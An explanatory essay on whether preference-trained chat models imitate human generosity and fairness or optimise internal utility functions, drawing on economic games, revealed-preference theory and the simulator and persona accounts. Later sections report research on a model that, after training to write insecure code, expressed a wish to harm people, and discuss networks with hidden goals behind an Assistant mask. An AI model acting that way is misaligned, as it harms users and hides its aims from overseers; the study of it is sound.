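# Do preference-trained language models imitate human social preferences or optimise utility functions that encode them?

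## How chat models are trained, and the human behaviours they resemble

A chat model is a language model trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Economists and computer scientists now test these models with games long used to measure generosity, trust and fairness in people. The models often make choices similar to people's, and sometimes more generous ones.

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, divided $100 with another player. The prompt described the model as a decision maker whose role was to divide the money, and the reply had to be one whole number, the dollars for the other player. The other player had no say, and the prompt did not mention fairness. On average the model gave away 46.4% of the money. People in the same position give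 about 28%, and a player who cared only about money would give nothing.

The figure of 46.4% is consistent with three readings. On the imitation reading, the model makes human-like choices because it reproduces patterns from human text, some of which later training on human ratings has made more or less likely. On the utility reading, training has left inside the network a quantity that tracks how good outcomes are, and the model acts to raise it. On the character reading, which lies between these two, the model simulates a character, and the preferences belong to that character.

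### From predicting text to answering questions

Training starts with an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

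The usual penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token. In the passage "we split the bill evenly", the penalty for "evenly" is about 2.3 if the network gave it a probability of 0.1, and about 0.7 if the probability was 0.5. Training adjusts the network to reduce this penalty over trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which predicts text and has not been trained on instructions or ratings.

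That penalty doesn't refer to money or anyone's welfare, but a network can't predict text about restaurant bills, inheritances and divorces very well without learning how people divide things. The training text also includes textbooks and papers describing economists' experiments. Feng, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios*, warn that it may already contain the classic games, in which case a good score can reflect memory more than strategic reasoning.

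A base model makes a poor assistant. Given an instruction to divide $100, it might continue with a number or with three more instructions, since both are plausible continuations of a document. So the developer fine-tunes it on example dialogues, in which people (or, often, other models) have written questions and good answers. The training program applies the same next-token penalty to the answers, so the model is still learning to imitate text, but from a narrower body of it.

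The next stage is preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer uses many of these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to score the preferred answer higher. The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program raises the probability of answers that score well. Training also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the chat model's probabilities move away from their values before this stage. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chat model directly on the comparisons.

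Raters judge whether a text is helpful, honest and polite, and no real money is at stake, so they probably prefer an answer that splits $100 evenly to one that keeps it all. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, suspect that training of this kind tilts models towards socially desirable answers at the expense of their own payoff in the game. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether models imitate social preferences or optimise for them, because ratings could either make one pattern of text more frequent or build something like a taste for equal shares.

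More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems with known results or code that must pass tests. A program checks the result and assigns the reward, so raters' preferences play no part. Models that go through a lot of this training tend to write out long working before they answer. Its effect on their behaviour in money games is less clear. With so much practice at finding correct answers, a model might treat dividing $100 as another maths problem and conclude that keeping everything pays best. Developers also mix and repeat these stages and publish only some of the details, so it is hard to attribute a behaviour to one stage without the base model for comparison.

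After training, the network still produces probabilities for the next token. A program uses them to draw one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At 1 the program uses the probabilities unchanged, and near 0 it takes the most likely token almost every time. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) sampled eight chat models at temperature 1, using ten wordings of the task and running each ten times. Most models' answers centred on an even split.

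Zhang and colleagues did not sample at all. They took the ten likeliest next tokens, kept those that were valid amounts, rescaled their probabilities to add up to one, and computed the weighted mean

mean gift = Σ x · P(x),

where P(x) is the rescaled probability of giving x dollars. A mean can hide a lot. A model that gives $50 nine times in ten and $10 the tenth time has a mean gift of $46, and so does a model that gives $46 every time. These would be rather different sorts of giver, if "giver" is the right word for either.

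### Four games and what people do in them

A social preference is a concern for what others receive or how they behaved, beyond one's own payoff. "Fairness" in this literature mostly means inequality aversion, the willingness to give up money to make shares more equal. Altruism is the wish that the other person have more, so an altruist might give to somebody richer, while a person who only dislikes inequality would not. Reciprocity means rewarding kind acts and punishing unkind ones, at a cost to oneself. Experimenters use a few very simple games to separate these motives, with mixed success.

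In the dictator game, which is the game in the opening case, one player (the dictator) gets, say, $10 and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. A purely selfish dictator would keep it all. Real dictators give about 28% on average, according to Engel's 2011 pooled analysis of many experiments, which both Zhang and colleagues and Einwiller and colleagues use as their human benchmark. Roughly two in three give something. But Capraro, Halpern and Perc point out in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* that the gifts cluster at two amounts, nothing and half, so the average falls between the two most common choices.

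The recipient cannot retaliate, so fear of the recipient can't explain the gift, but altruism or inequality aversion could. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) points to a third possibility, a social norm of equal division. Breaking the norm causes psychological discomfort, which depends on how far the dictator departs from an equal split and how inclined she is to follow rules.

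In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers part of the $10 to a stranger, the responder, who accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who expects this offers $1 if only whole dollars are allowed. In practice, people offer about 40% on average, and responders refuse roughly one positive offer in six. The online course notes *Social preferences* describe an experiment across 15 small-scale societies in which the mean offer was well above zero in every one, so this behaviour is not limited to students at rich universities.

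Refusals are stronger evidence against pure self-interest than offers are. A responder who rejects $2 gives up that money and costs the proposer $8, which pure self-interest cannot explain in a one-off game between strangers. A large offer could be merely prudent, since the proposer may expect a low one to be rejected. But Capraro and colleagues report that proposers typically offer more than they believe is necessary, so some of the generosity seems to be real.

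In the trust game, an investor has $10 and can send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever she sends, and the trustee returns as much of the tripled sum as he likes. If she sends all $10, he receives $30, and if he returns $15, both end up better off than they started. But a selfish trustee returns nothing, so a selfish investor who foresees this sends nothing, and no money is tripled.

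People do slightly better than that. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites human averages in which investors send about 50% of their money and trustees return about 37% of the tripled amount. An investor who starts with $10 would send $5, get back about $5.55 of the trustee's $15, and finish with $10.55, having risked $5 to gain 55 cents. The trustee's repayment is clearer evidence of reciprocity than the investor's transfer, because he has nothing further to gain from her.

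Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications of the trust game with more than 23,000 participants. They found that the amount people send depends significantly on whether the other player is simulated. This complicates comparing people with chat models, because a prompt seldom makes clear whether the "other player" is a person, a program or nobody.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version Affonso used, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two selfish players both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

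In theory, selfish players still defect in every round when the game is repeated ten times and they know which round is last. Repetition could encourage cooperation because a player can punish a defection in the next round, but no round follows the tenth, so both defect there. Both players know this, so cooperating in round nine gains them nothing in round ten, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each player gets 10 points instead of the 30 that steady cooperation would have given them.

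Human players only partly follow this argument. Affonso gives an average cooperation rate of about 37% for the one-shot game. In repeated games with a fixed end, cooperation falls as the end approaches, typically to between 10% and 20% in the final round. Early cooperation is weak evidence of a social preference, because a selfish player who thinks her opponent may return favours has good reason to cooperate for a while and then defect. Cooperation in the final round is harder to explain this way.

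### Loss aversion

A coin flip that wins $12 on heads and loses $10 on tails gains $1 on average, so someone who cared only about expected money would take the gamble, but many people would rather not. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The textbook weight is about two, though estimates vary considerably between studies and people. With a weight of two, the gamble is worth ½ × 12 − ½ × 2 × 10 = −4, and the prize for heads would have to exceed $20 to make it attractive.

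Loss aversion isn't a social preference, since the coin-flip involves no other person, but it raises the same question about a chat model. Human text includes many examples of people turning down such bets, and many textbook explanations of why they do. A model that declines the coin-flip may be reproducing that text, or it may have an internal utility that falls faster for losses than it rises for gains.

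### Why the answer matters

Companies have begun to use chat models as agents that buy, negotiate and settle disputes for people. Suppose a company tests a model in the dictator game, sees an even split, and puts it to work on contracts with suppliers. If the model split the money evenly because its internal utility includes a dislike of unequal shares, that dislike should carry over to the contracts, even though no prompt there asks anyone to divide $100 with another player. If the even split came from a text pattern tied to the wording of a famous experiment, it might vanish when the wording changed. Zhang and colleagues likewise ask whether such behaviour reflects a general pattern for social decisions or a response to cues in one particular setting. There is some cause for worry, since Cook and colleagues found that near-even offers moved towards self-interest when they presented the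 division as a currency exchange.

If a model optimises an internal utility function, it may find ways to increase that utility that no test covered. The risk is the same even if the function produces choices that look kind in a $10 game.

Changing the wording of a choice cannot settle whether a model is optimising a utility function or imitating people, because human choices also change with wording. Capraro and colleagues review experiments in which cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma depended on whether the experimenter called it "the community game" or "the Wall Street game". In other experiments, responders in the ultimatum game turned down offers more often when the button was labelled as rejecting the offer than when it was labelled as reducing the proposer's payoff. Few would conclude that these people have no preferences, since the new words may have changed how they understood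 the situation, and therefore what they thought was right. A model whose choices stay the same under new wording could still be imitating people, because human writing about fair dealing covers suppliers and contracts as well as laboratory games, and a good enough imitator would have learned from all of it.

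## What it means for a model to have a utility function

The claim that a chat model has a utility function could mean one of three things. The weakest is that some numerical ranking of outcomes fits the model's choices, whatever produced them. This is often all that economists mean when they talk about a shopper's utility. A stronger claim is that the network contains an internal utility, a quantity that tracks how good outcomes are and causes the choices. The strongest, which the utility reading requires, is that the model also searches, by predicting where each possible action would lead and taking the one that raises this quantity most.

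We can describe the Llama model that gave away 46.4% of its $100 with a utility function that assigns its highest values to near-even splits. We can do this without looking inside the network, so the description doesn't tell us whether anything in the network corresponds to that function, or whether the model uses it to search for better actions.

### When a utility function fits

Economists often infer preferences from choices. If a shopper takes an orange when she could have had an apple, she has revealed a preference for the orange. A utility function fits her preferences if, for any two options, it gives a higher number to the one she prefers, or the same number to both if she ranks them equally.

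The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that a utility function can represent preferences over a finite set of options exactly when those preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the chooser prefers one or ranks them equal. They are transitive if, whenever B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, C is at least as good as A. When both conditions hold, we can rank the options from worst to best and number them accordingly.

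A cycle makes this impossible. Take three ways to divide $100, with the model's share first: 50/50, 70/30 and 90/10. Suppose a model picks 50/50 over 70/30, 70/30 over 90/10, and 90/10 over 50/50. A function that fits would need

u(50/50) > u(70/30) > u(90/10) > u(50/50),

so u(50/50) would have to be greater than itself. Philosophers also object to cycles because they can cost money. A chooser with these preferences might pay $1 to swap 50/50 for 90/10, another $1 to swap that for 70/30, and a third to get back to 50/50, where she started.

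Completeness is easier to satisfy. If preferences are just choices, and the chooser has to choose, the preferences are automatically complete. An experimenter who tells a chat model to answer only "A" or "B" gets a complete set of choices even if the model would otherwise have declined to compare the options.

Transitivity can also be easy to satisfy if the test has few options. Three options make three pairs and eight possible patterns of choice, only two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random between the options in each pair would pass three times in four. With ten options there are 45 pairs, and random choices would produce a consistent ranking about once in ten million attempts.

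The numbers in such a function show only the order of the options, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 describe the same preferences. To measure how much better one option is than another, the experimenter needs to use gambles. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam counts as 0 and Cardiff as 1, Bangkok is worth ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾. This assumes she values a gamble at its average utility. A ranking alone can't show loss aversion, which depends on how far apart the utilities are.

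### Choices from a budget

An experimenter can also give the chooser a budget and vary the prices. The chooser reveals a preference for one bundle of goods over another by taking it when she could afford the other, and the preference is strict if the other would have left her with money to spare. A cycle is a chain of revealed preferences that leads back to the bundle it started from. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat worked out which sets of budget choices a utility function can explain. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state his theorem in terms of cycles. A consumer who maximises a continuous and increasing utility function could have produced the data if and only if the data contain no cycle with a strict preference.

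The theorem applies to sharing money as well as to shopping. Suppose a model has 100 tokens to divide with another player. In the first round, a token is worth $1 to the model and $2 to the other player. The model keeps 80 tokens, so it gets $80 and the other player gets $40. In the second round, the values are swapped. The model keeps 20 tokens, so it gets $40 and the other player gets $80.

No increasing function fits both choices. In the first round the model could have kept 50 tokens, for $50 and $100, which is better for both players than $40 and $80. It took $80 and $40 instead, so

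u(80, 40) ≥ u(50, 100) > u(40, 80).

In the second round it could have had $100 and $50, which is better for both than $80 and $40, but it took $40 and $80. So

u(40, 80) ≥ u(100, 50) > u(80, 40),

which contradicts the first line.

Afriat's theorem would be empty if it didn't require the utility function to be increasing, because a function that gave every outcome the same number would fit any choices. But this requirement also rules out some ordinary social preferences. A responder in the ultimatum game who refuses $2 when the proposer would keep $8 prefers nothing for both players to something for both. No function that increases with both payoffs fits that refusal, but one with a large enough penalty for inequality does. A model that fails Afriat's test may therefore still have a utility function, but one that doesn't always increase with both payoffs.

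### Choices that vary from run to run

A chat model's sampled answers vary, and people aren't perfectly consistent either. A random-utility model allows for this by making the better option more likely instead of certain. In its commonest form, the probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = exp(u_i/λ) / Σ_j exp(u_j/λ),

where u_i is the utility of option i, λ is the amount of noise, and the sum runs over all the options on offer.

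Suppose an even split has utility 2 and keeping everything has utility 1. With λ = 1, the probability of the even split is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. It rises to 0.88 with less noise (λ = 0.5) and falls to 0.62 with more (λ = 2). The probability depends only on the gap between the utilities divided by λ, so doubling both the utilities and λ leaves it unchanged.

With just two options, the formula fits any mixture of answers. If a model splits evenly nine times in ten, a utility gap of λ × ln 9, or about 2.2λ, reproduces that rate exactly. With three options, the formula can fail to fit. Suppose a model prefers 50/50 to 70/30 in 73% of runs, and 70/30 to 90/10 in 73% of runs. Each gap is then about λ, so the gap between 50/50 and 90/10 is about 2λ, and the formula predicts that the model will prefer 50/50 to 90/10 in 88% of runs. If it did so in only 60%, no set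 of utilities would fit with λ held constant, even though the choices contain no cycle.

The last step of a language model has the same form as noisy utility maximisation. The network gives each possible token a score, and the sampling program divides the scores by the temperature, takes exponentials and rescales them to add up to one. Calling the scores utilities and the temperature λ would only relabel them, and would make every language model a noisy utility maximiser over every token it writes. The score for the token "50" applies to one prompt, but the utility of an even split would also have to apply to a prompt that lists the even split as option B, where the model has to write "B" to choose it.

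### The objection that a fit comes cheap

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has a construction that makes the relabelling trick completely general. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, starts from a system whose behaviour is known in full, so that for any history of events one can tell what it would do next. His argument, with its assumptions spelled out, runs like this:

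1. A utility function may assign numbers to outcomes under any description.
2. The description may include the whole history up to the choice, and the action itself.
3. So, for any system, one can define a function that gives 1 to whatever the system would do after a given history, and 0 to anything else.
4. The system scores 1 at every step, and any system that behaved differently would score less.
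5. Every system therefore maximises some utility function, so learning that a system does so reveals nothing about it.

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches. Its twitching perfectly maximises some function, but few people would say it has a goal for that reason.

The same move removes the cycle in the three splits. If we count "50/50 when the alternative was 70/30" and "50/50 when the alternative was 90/10" as different outcomes, and do the same for the other splits, the three choices involve six outcomes, none of which appears twice.

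The steps are valid, so a critic has to question either the freedom in the first two premises or the importance of the conclusion. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* questions the importance. It accepts that the argument is technically sound, but replies that saying a system can usefully be modelled as a maximiser is a stronger claim than saying it can be modelled as one. This seems right. Ten utilities can summarise the 45 pairwise choices among ten options, and once a few of those choices have revealed most of the ranking, we can predict the rest and check whether the predictions are correct. Shah's function has a separate entry for every situation, so an observer can fill it in only after seeing what the system does.

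The other reply is to restrict what utility may depend on. If it may depend only on the two players' payoffs, "50/50" is the same outcome wherever it appears, and the preferences are cyclic again. Claiming that a model has a utility function then implies that its choice shouldn't change when the options are reordered or when the division is presented as a currency exchange. The currency-exchange framing did change the offers of the models that Cook and colleagues tested.

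A payoffs-only rule can be too strict, however. A responder who reciprocates might refuse $2 from a proposer who could have offered $5, but accept $2 from one who had nothing better to offer. No payoffs-only function fits both choices, because the payoffs are the same. The experimenter could let utility depend on the proposer's alternatives as well, but each such addition makes the function easier to fit, and with enough of them it becomes Shah's. To guard against this, the experimenter can decide what utility may depend on before seeing the data, and then test the function on new choices.

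The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two restrictions of this sort, one that trades fit against simplicity and one that limits which differences between outcomes a chooser may reasonably care about. It also describes philosophers who accept that any preferences will fit, and who treat expected utility as a way of organising an agent's desires and beliefs rather than as a test the agent could fail. Their position is coherent, but if we accept it, a fitted utility function can't help us choose between the imitation reading and the utility reading.

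Researchers have begun to test models for this kind of carry-over. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) checks whether a model that prefers one option to another still prefers it when it has more of what makes it attractive. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) found that a minor change of prompt often flipped the model's choice.

### From fitting the choices to causing them

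Even a demanding test of fit can't establish an internal utility. Consider a lookup table with a single entry: whenever someone asks it to divide anything, it answers "half". Give it the token game at any exchange rate, and it keeps 50 tokens and gives away 50. These are exactly the choices of an agent that maximises

u = (own payoff) × (other player's payoff),

because the product is always largest when half the tokens go to each player. The function depends only on payoffs, it rises with both as long as neither is zero, and it passes Afriat's test on any number of budgets. But the table contains nothing that tracks how good an outcome is.

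Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that being able to represent something in a certain way doesn't mean it is that way. One can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but it isn't one. In their more elaborate example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his dispositions to choose unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain plan would do it, but he still chooses what keeps her safe. A utility function fitted to his choices would be the same before and after the blow, so after the blow it would no longer describe what he wants.

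One could object that such a mind is impossible, because wanting something is just being disposed to choose it. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection assumes a connection between desires and choices that doesn't follow from the mathematics. They also doubt that the assumption holds for people, who will leave a room to get away from a cockroach they know is harmless.

Some economists and philosophers hold that preferences merely represent choices. On that view, utility is always utility as description, and the lookup table has a utility function just as a person does. The view may suit the study of markets, but it would leave no difference between the readings here, since an imitator and an optimiser that made the same choices would have the same preferences by definition.

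Evidence for an internal utility has to come at least partly from inside the network. A researcher would look for a pattern of activity that rises with the goodness of outcomes, including outcomes that weren't used to find the pattern. Such a pattern might not affect the network's choices, since the network might represent how good an outcome is only because this helps it predict that somebody in the text will be pleased. So the researcher would also need to change the activity during a run and check whether the choices shift in the predicted direction while unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic, stay intact. It also matters whom the outcome is good for, because a network that can follow a novel presumably tracks what is good for each of several characters. On the character reading, the quantity behind the network's choices is how good the outcome is for one of those characters.

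### Searching for better actions

A system can have something like an internal utility without searching for ways to raise it. A thermostat set to 20°C turns the heating on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer, so the utility function −|T − 20|, where T is the room temperature, fits its behaviour. In an old mechanical thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes the switch. The bend tracks how far the room is from 20°C and causes the switching, so in a weak sense the strip carries an internal utility. A stricter reader might reject even that, because the strip registers only the present temperature and not the results of different actions. Nothing in the thermostat predicts what the switch will do, so if an electrician wires it to an air conditioner by mistake, the thermostat will turn on the cooling in a cold room and leave it on.

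A traditional chess engine makes predictions by trying out moves, replies and replies to replies. It scores each resulting position and plays the move that leads to the best score it can force. If a programmer raises the value of a knight in the scoring rule, the engine starts to protect its knights. Its moves fit a utility function, its code computes that function as a score, and its search uses the score to choose moves. How much trouble an optimiser could cause depends partly on which actions it considers. The chess engine considers only legal moves, so it never evaluates actions outside the game, such as bribing the opponent.

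A chess engine's moves are a poor guide to whether it searches. Some engines use a neural network that can still play well without looking ahead, by choosing the move it rates highest after a single pass. It is similarly hard to tell whether a chat model that replies with one number has searched, since any search would have to happen inside one run of the network. A model that writes out its working first can list possible gifts and compare them in the text, though the written comparison may not determine its answer.

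People don't always search either. A woman might split everything evenly because her parents taught her to. A utility function that ranks equal shares first will fit her choices. Philosophers represent many moral rules this way, by counting the character of an act as part of its outcome, although absolute prohibitions are harder to represent because almost any act has some tiny chance of breaking one. But when she divides the money, she doesn't weigh her share against anyone else's, consult any quantity or compare alternatives. If many participants in dictator games are like her, a model could match human generosity perfectly, and for similar reasons, without optimising anything.

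Suppose someone always chooses equal payoffs. To test whether she is following a rule, we could offer her a choice where equality costs money, such as $10 for each player or $90 for her and $60 for the other player. If she gives up equality once it costs enough, she is probably weighing it against something else. If she never does, she may be following a rule or giving equality enormous weight, and we can't tell which from her choices.

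Evidence of search would come from cases where the familiar action no longer serves the supposed goal. Suppose a model seems to have an internal utility that falls as shares become more unequal. An experimenter could change a dictator game in which the model has $100 to divide, so that the other player receives three times the gift, less a $20 fee. Giving the usual $50 would now leave the model with $50 and the other player with $130, while giving $30 would leave each with $70. A model that chooses gifts by calculating which makes the shares most equal should give $30, and should change the amount when the fee changes. A model that repeats a familiar pattern would probably still give $50. A gift of $30 would not rule out imitation, since the model could have learned from people who do this calculation. To test for that, a researcher would have to alter the internal quantity so that it favoured,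 say, the largest total payout, and see whether the model then gave away all $100.

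## What it means for a model to imitate human preferences

A model could imitate people's choices by reciting a known result. Its training text contains many statements like "people offer 40 to 50 per cent", and a model that has learned them can offer 45% in the ultimatum game from recall alone. It could also match the distribution of human answers, so that over many runs it makes each choice, such as keeping everything or splitting evenly, about as often as people do. Or it could simulate a person by producing the choice that would follow from someone's motives in the situation the prompt describes.

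In a famous game, all of these can lead to the same numbers. They come apart in a game that nobody has written about.

### A game in no textbook

Suppose Ana has $40 and Ben, a stranger, has nothing. Ana can press a button up to ten times, and each press takes $2 from her and gives Ben $8. If she is selfish, she won't press it. If she wants equal shares, she will press it four times, which leaves them with $32 each. If she wants the largest total, she will press it ten times, which leaves her with $20 and Ben with $80.

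A model that repeats known results has none for this game, so it has to use one from another game. The obvious choice is "half", which here means five of the ten presses and leaves Ana with $30 and Ben with $40. Five presses is an odd place to stop, because it is past equality but well short of the largest total.

A model that matches distributions has a similar problem, because nobody has recorded how people play this game. It could copy the pattern from the dictator game, where gifts cluster at nothing and half, and press zero times in some runs and five times in others. A model that simulates people would produce clusters at zero, four and perhaps ten presses, since some people would be selfish, some would want equal shares and a few would care about the total. If each press gave Ben $18 instead of $8, the equal-shares cluster would move to two presses, which leaves $36 each, while the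 cluster copied from the dictator game would stay at five.

We can write the simulating model's choices as a mixture,

P(choice | prompt) = Σ_c P(c | prompt) · P(choice | c, prompt),

where c runs over the characters the model might simulate. The first factor is the probability of each character, and the second is the probability that this character would make the choice. If 50% of runs simulate a selfish Ana, 40% an Ana who wants equal shares and 10% an Ana who wants the largest total, the mean is 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 presses.

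The formula fits any distribution of answers, so a good fit doesn't prove that a model simulates anyone. Having the model play several games in one conversation would give better evidence. A person who never presses the button would probably return little in a trust game too. A model that matched each game's distribution separately might keep everything in one game and return half in the next. If the model is simulating a person, a stingy answer in the first game should make stingy answers more likely in the others.

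### Simulators and role play

The pseudonymous writer janus developed the idea of simulation in "Simulators", a September 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, using an analogy with physics. The laws of physics govern everything a student does in an exam, but if she fails, we draw conclusions about her ability and not about the laws. Janus compares the network to the laws, and the characters in the text, which janus calls simulacra, to the student. A network can continue a story that has a miser and a philanthropist in the same scene, so it would be strange to attribute either character's goals to the network. It may also predict that the miser's plan will fail, because such plans often fail in stories.

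Andreas made a related argument in the same year. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) summarises it as the claim that a model trained on human text learns to model the people who wrote it, and that a prompt selects one of them.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied the idea to conversation. A developer can turn a base model into a rough assistant by starting the text with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue. The model then continues with what such a character would plausibly say, but it doesn't settle on one character in advance. Shanahan and his colleagues compared this to the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A chat model asked to think of an object doesn't choose one, but gives answers that are consistent with each other. If the user asks it to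 reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

Something similar may happen when a model plays Ana. Before the first press, the prompt fits both a selfish Ana and a generous one. Her first choice rules out some possible Anas, and her later choices have to be consistent with it. A new run might produce a different Ana, so asking how generous the model "really" is might be like asking which object it was really thinking of.

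Shanahan and colleagues argue that a base model has no preferences or goals of its own, and that it is "role-play all the way down". They limit this claim to base models and say that the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down after reinforcement learning. This limit matters here because the chat models that economists test have been through preference training.

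### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, extend the idea to trained chat models. They don't claim that the idea is new. In their account, a network first learns to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and science-fiction robots. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character that users talk to.

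Each training example works as evidence about who the Assistant is. It makes versions of the Assistant who would have given that answer more probable, and other versions less probable. Training leaves a range of possible Assistants, which the prompt narrows further. The recommended way to predict what the model will do is to ask what the Assistant would do.

Raters who prefer considerate answers to questions about break-ups and job applications make a considerate Assistant more probable, and a considerate person would probably share $100 with a stranger. This could explain why a model splits the money equally in a dictator game, even if no rater ever saw such a game.

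On this account, the Assistant may vary from one conversation to the next, and the network may simulate it badly. Sometimes the network stops simulating it at all. For example, when a user asks for the same word over and over, the output can degenerate into something like raw training text. Training can also give the Assistant skills that no earlier character had.

The best evidence for the account comes from cases where training on one narrow task changes behaviour elsewhere. Betley and colleagues trained a model to put security holes in its answers to ordinary coding requests. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then expressed a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that a person who secretly sabotages a user's program is probably malicious, so the training made a malicious Assistant more probable. When researchers changed the training examples so that the user openly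 asked for insecure code, the harmful behaviour elsewhere disappeared. This comparison is persuasive because the code was the same both times, and only what it implied about its author differed. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states.

A sceptic could object that the account could also have explained the opposite results. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than wicked, so if the model had stayed friendly, a supporter could have said it was simulating a careless programmer. This objection is fair, though it is harder to make about the bird names, which few people use today. Making predictions in advance would help address it. For example, if the account is right, training a model to cheat suppliers in contract talks should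 make it press Ana's button less often, and the effect should shrink if the training prompts openly ask for cheating.

The behavioural evidence is less decisive. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, which was in charge of a small vending business, promised to hand over a customer's order itself and described the blazer and tie it had on. Developers presumably didn't train Claude to talk as if it were human, so this behaviour probably comes from human characters in the training text. But nearly everyone who writes about sugar cravings is human, so a model that only copied common phrases would also write "our ancestors".

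Evidence from inside networks is harder to explain as copied phrases. Marks and colleagues describe a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that appears both when the Assistant faces an ethical dilemma and when a character in a story does. Templeton and colleagues found patterns that were active on text about flattering or secretive people. When they added these patterns to the network's activity, the Assistant became flattering or secretive. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the network's activity that separates the Assistant from less assistant-like characters. They also found it in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

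These results suggest that the Assistant shares many of its internal mechanisms with other characters. Researchers may be overestimating how many, because patterns from the first stage of training may be easier to recognise than new ones that later training created. Minder and colleagues put the new patterns at under 1% in the setting they studied. None of these findings is about generosity or fairness, so applying them to money games is an extrapolation.

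### Goals outside the Assistant

Marks and colleagues leave open whether a trained network also has goals of its own, separate from those of any character it plays. In one popular picture, the network is a shoggoth, an alien monster from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no goals itself.

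They also describe a possibility between these extremes. Suppose training rewards a model for keeping users engaged. The network might learn to estimate how bored the user is and switch to a livelier character when boredom rises. None of the characters would have the goal of holding the user's attention, but the system as a whole would behave as if it had that goal.

In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which a user flips a coin to decide which of two tasks to set. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, one of the model's favourite tasks, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply, one of its least favourite. The passage stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, the trained model gave the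 favoured result a much higher probability overall, while the base model typically stayed near 50%.

The user was speaking in this passage, so a model that merely simulated the user should have treated the coin as fair. The result counts against the view that a trained chat model is still a pure predictor of text. It could mean that the network itself has preferences, that the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters, or that the network has learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would like. If the traits do carry over, they might also distort the results of money games, since a chat model asked to play an ordinary person might play someone nicer than an ordinary person.

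### What a simulation has to compute

The character reading makes it harder to distinguish imitating a preference from having one, because simulating someone who weighs outcomes may require the network to weigh them itself. Marks and colleagues give an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The base model wrote that David put his own ambitions first and gave her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that writing this requires modelling what both people believe and want. That claim may be too strong to rest on one story, since betrayal by a rival is a familiar plot.

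The argument works better for a large set of unfamiliar cases. If Ana starts with S dollars, and each press takes c dollars from her and gives g dollars to Ben, their shares are equal after

n = S / (c + g)

presses. With the original numbers, this is 40 / (2 + 8) = 4. A model could get that right by luck, but to predict an equality-loving Ana for any S, c and g, it has to compute this ratio or something equivalent. If Ana would accept some inequality to save herself enough money, the network also has to compute how she trades one against the other. It would then contain a quantity that does much the same job as her utility.

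The network might not search as Ana would, though. She might imagine the result of each number of presses and compare them, while the network divides S by c + g without comparing any results.

Even if the network computes something like a utility, that utility may be the character's. A novelist can calculate what a miser would do with $40 using the miser's values, even if she is generous herself. Similarly, finding Ana's utility inside the network would show that the network computes a preference, but not that the preference is the network's own.

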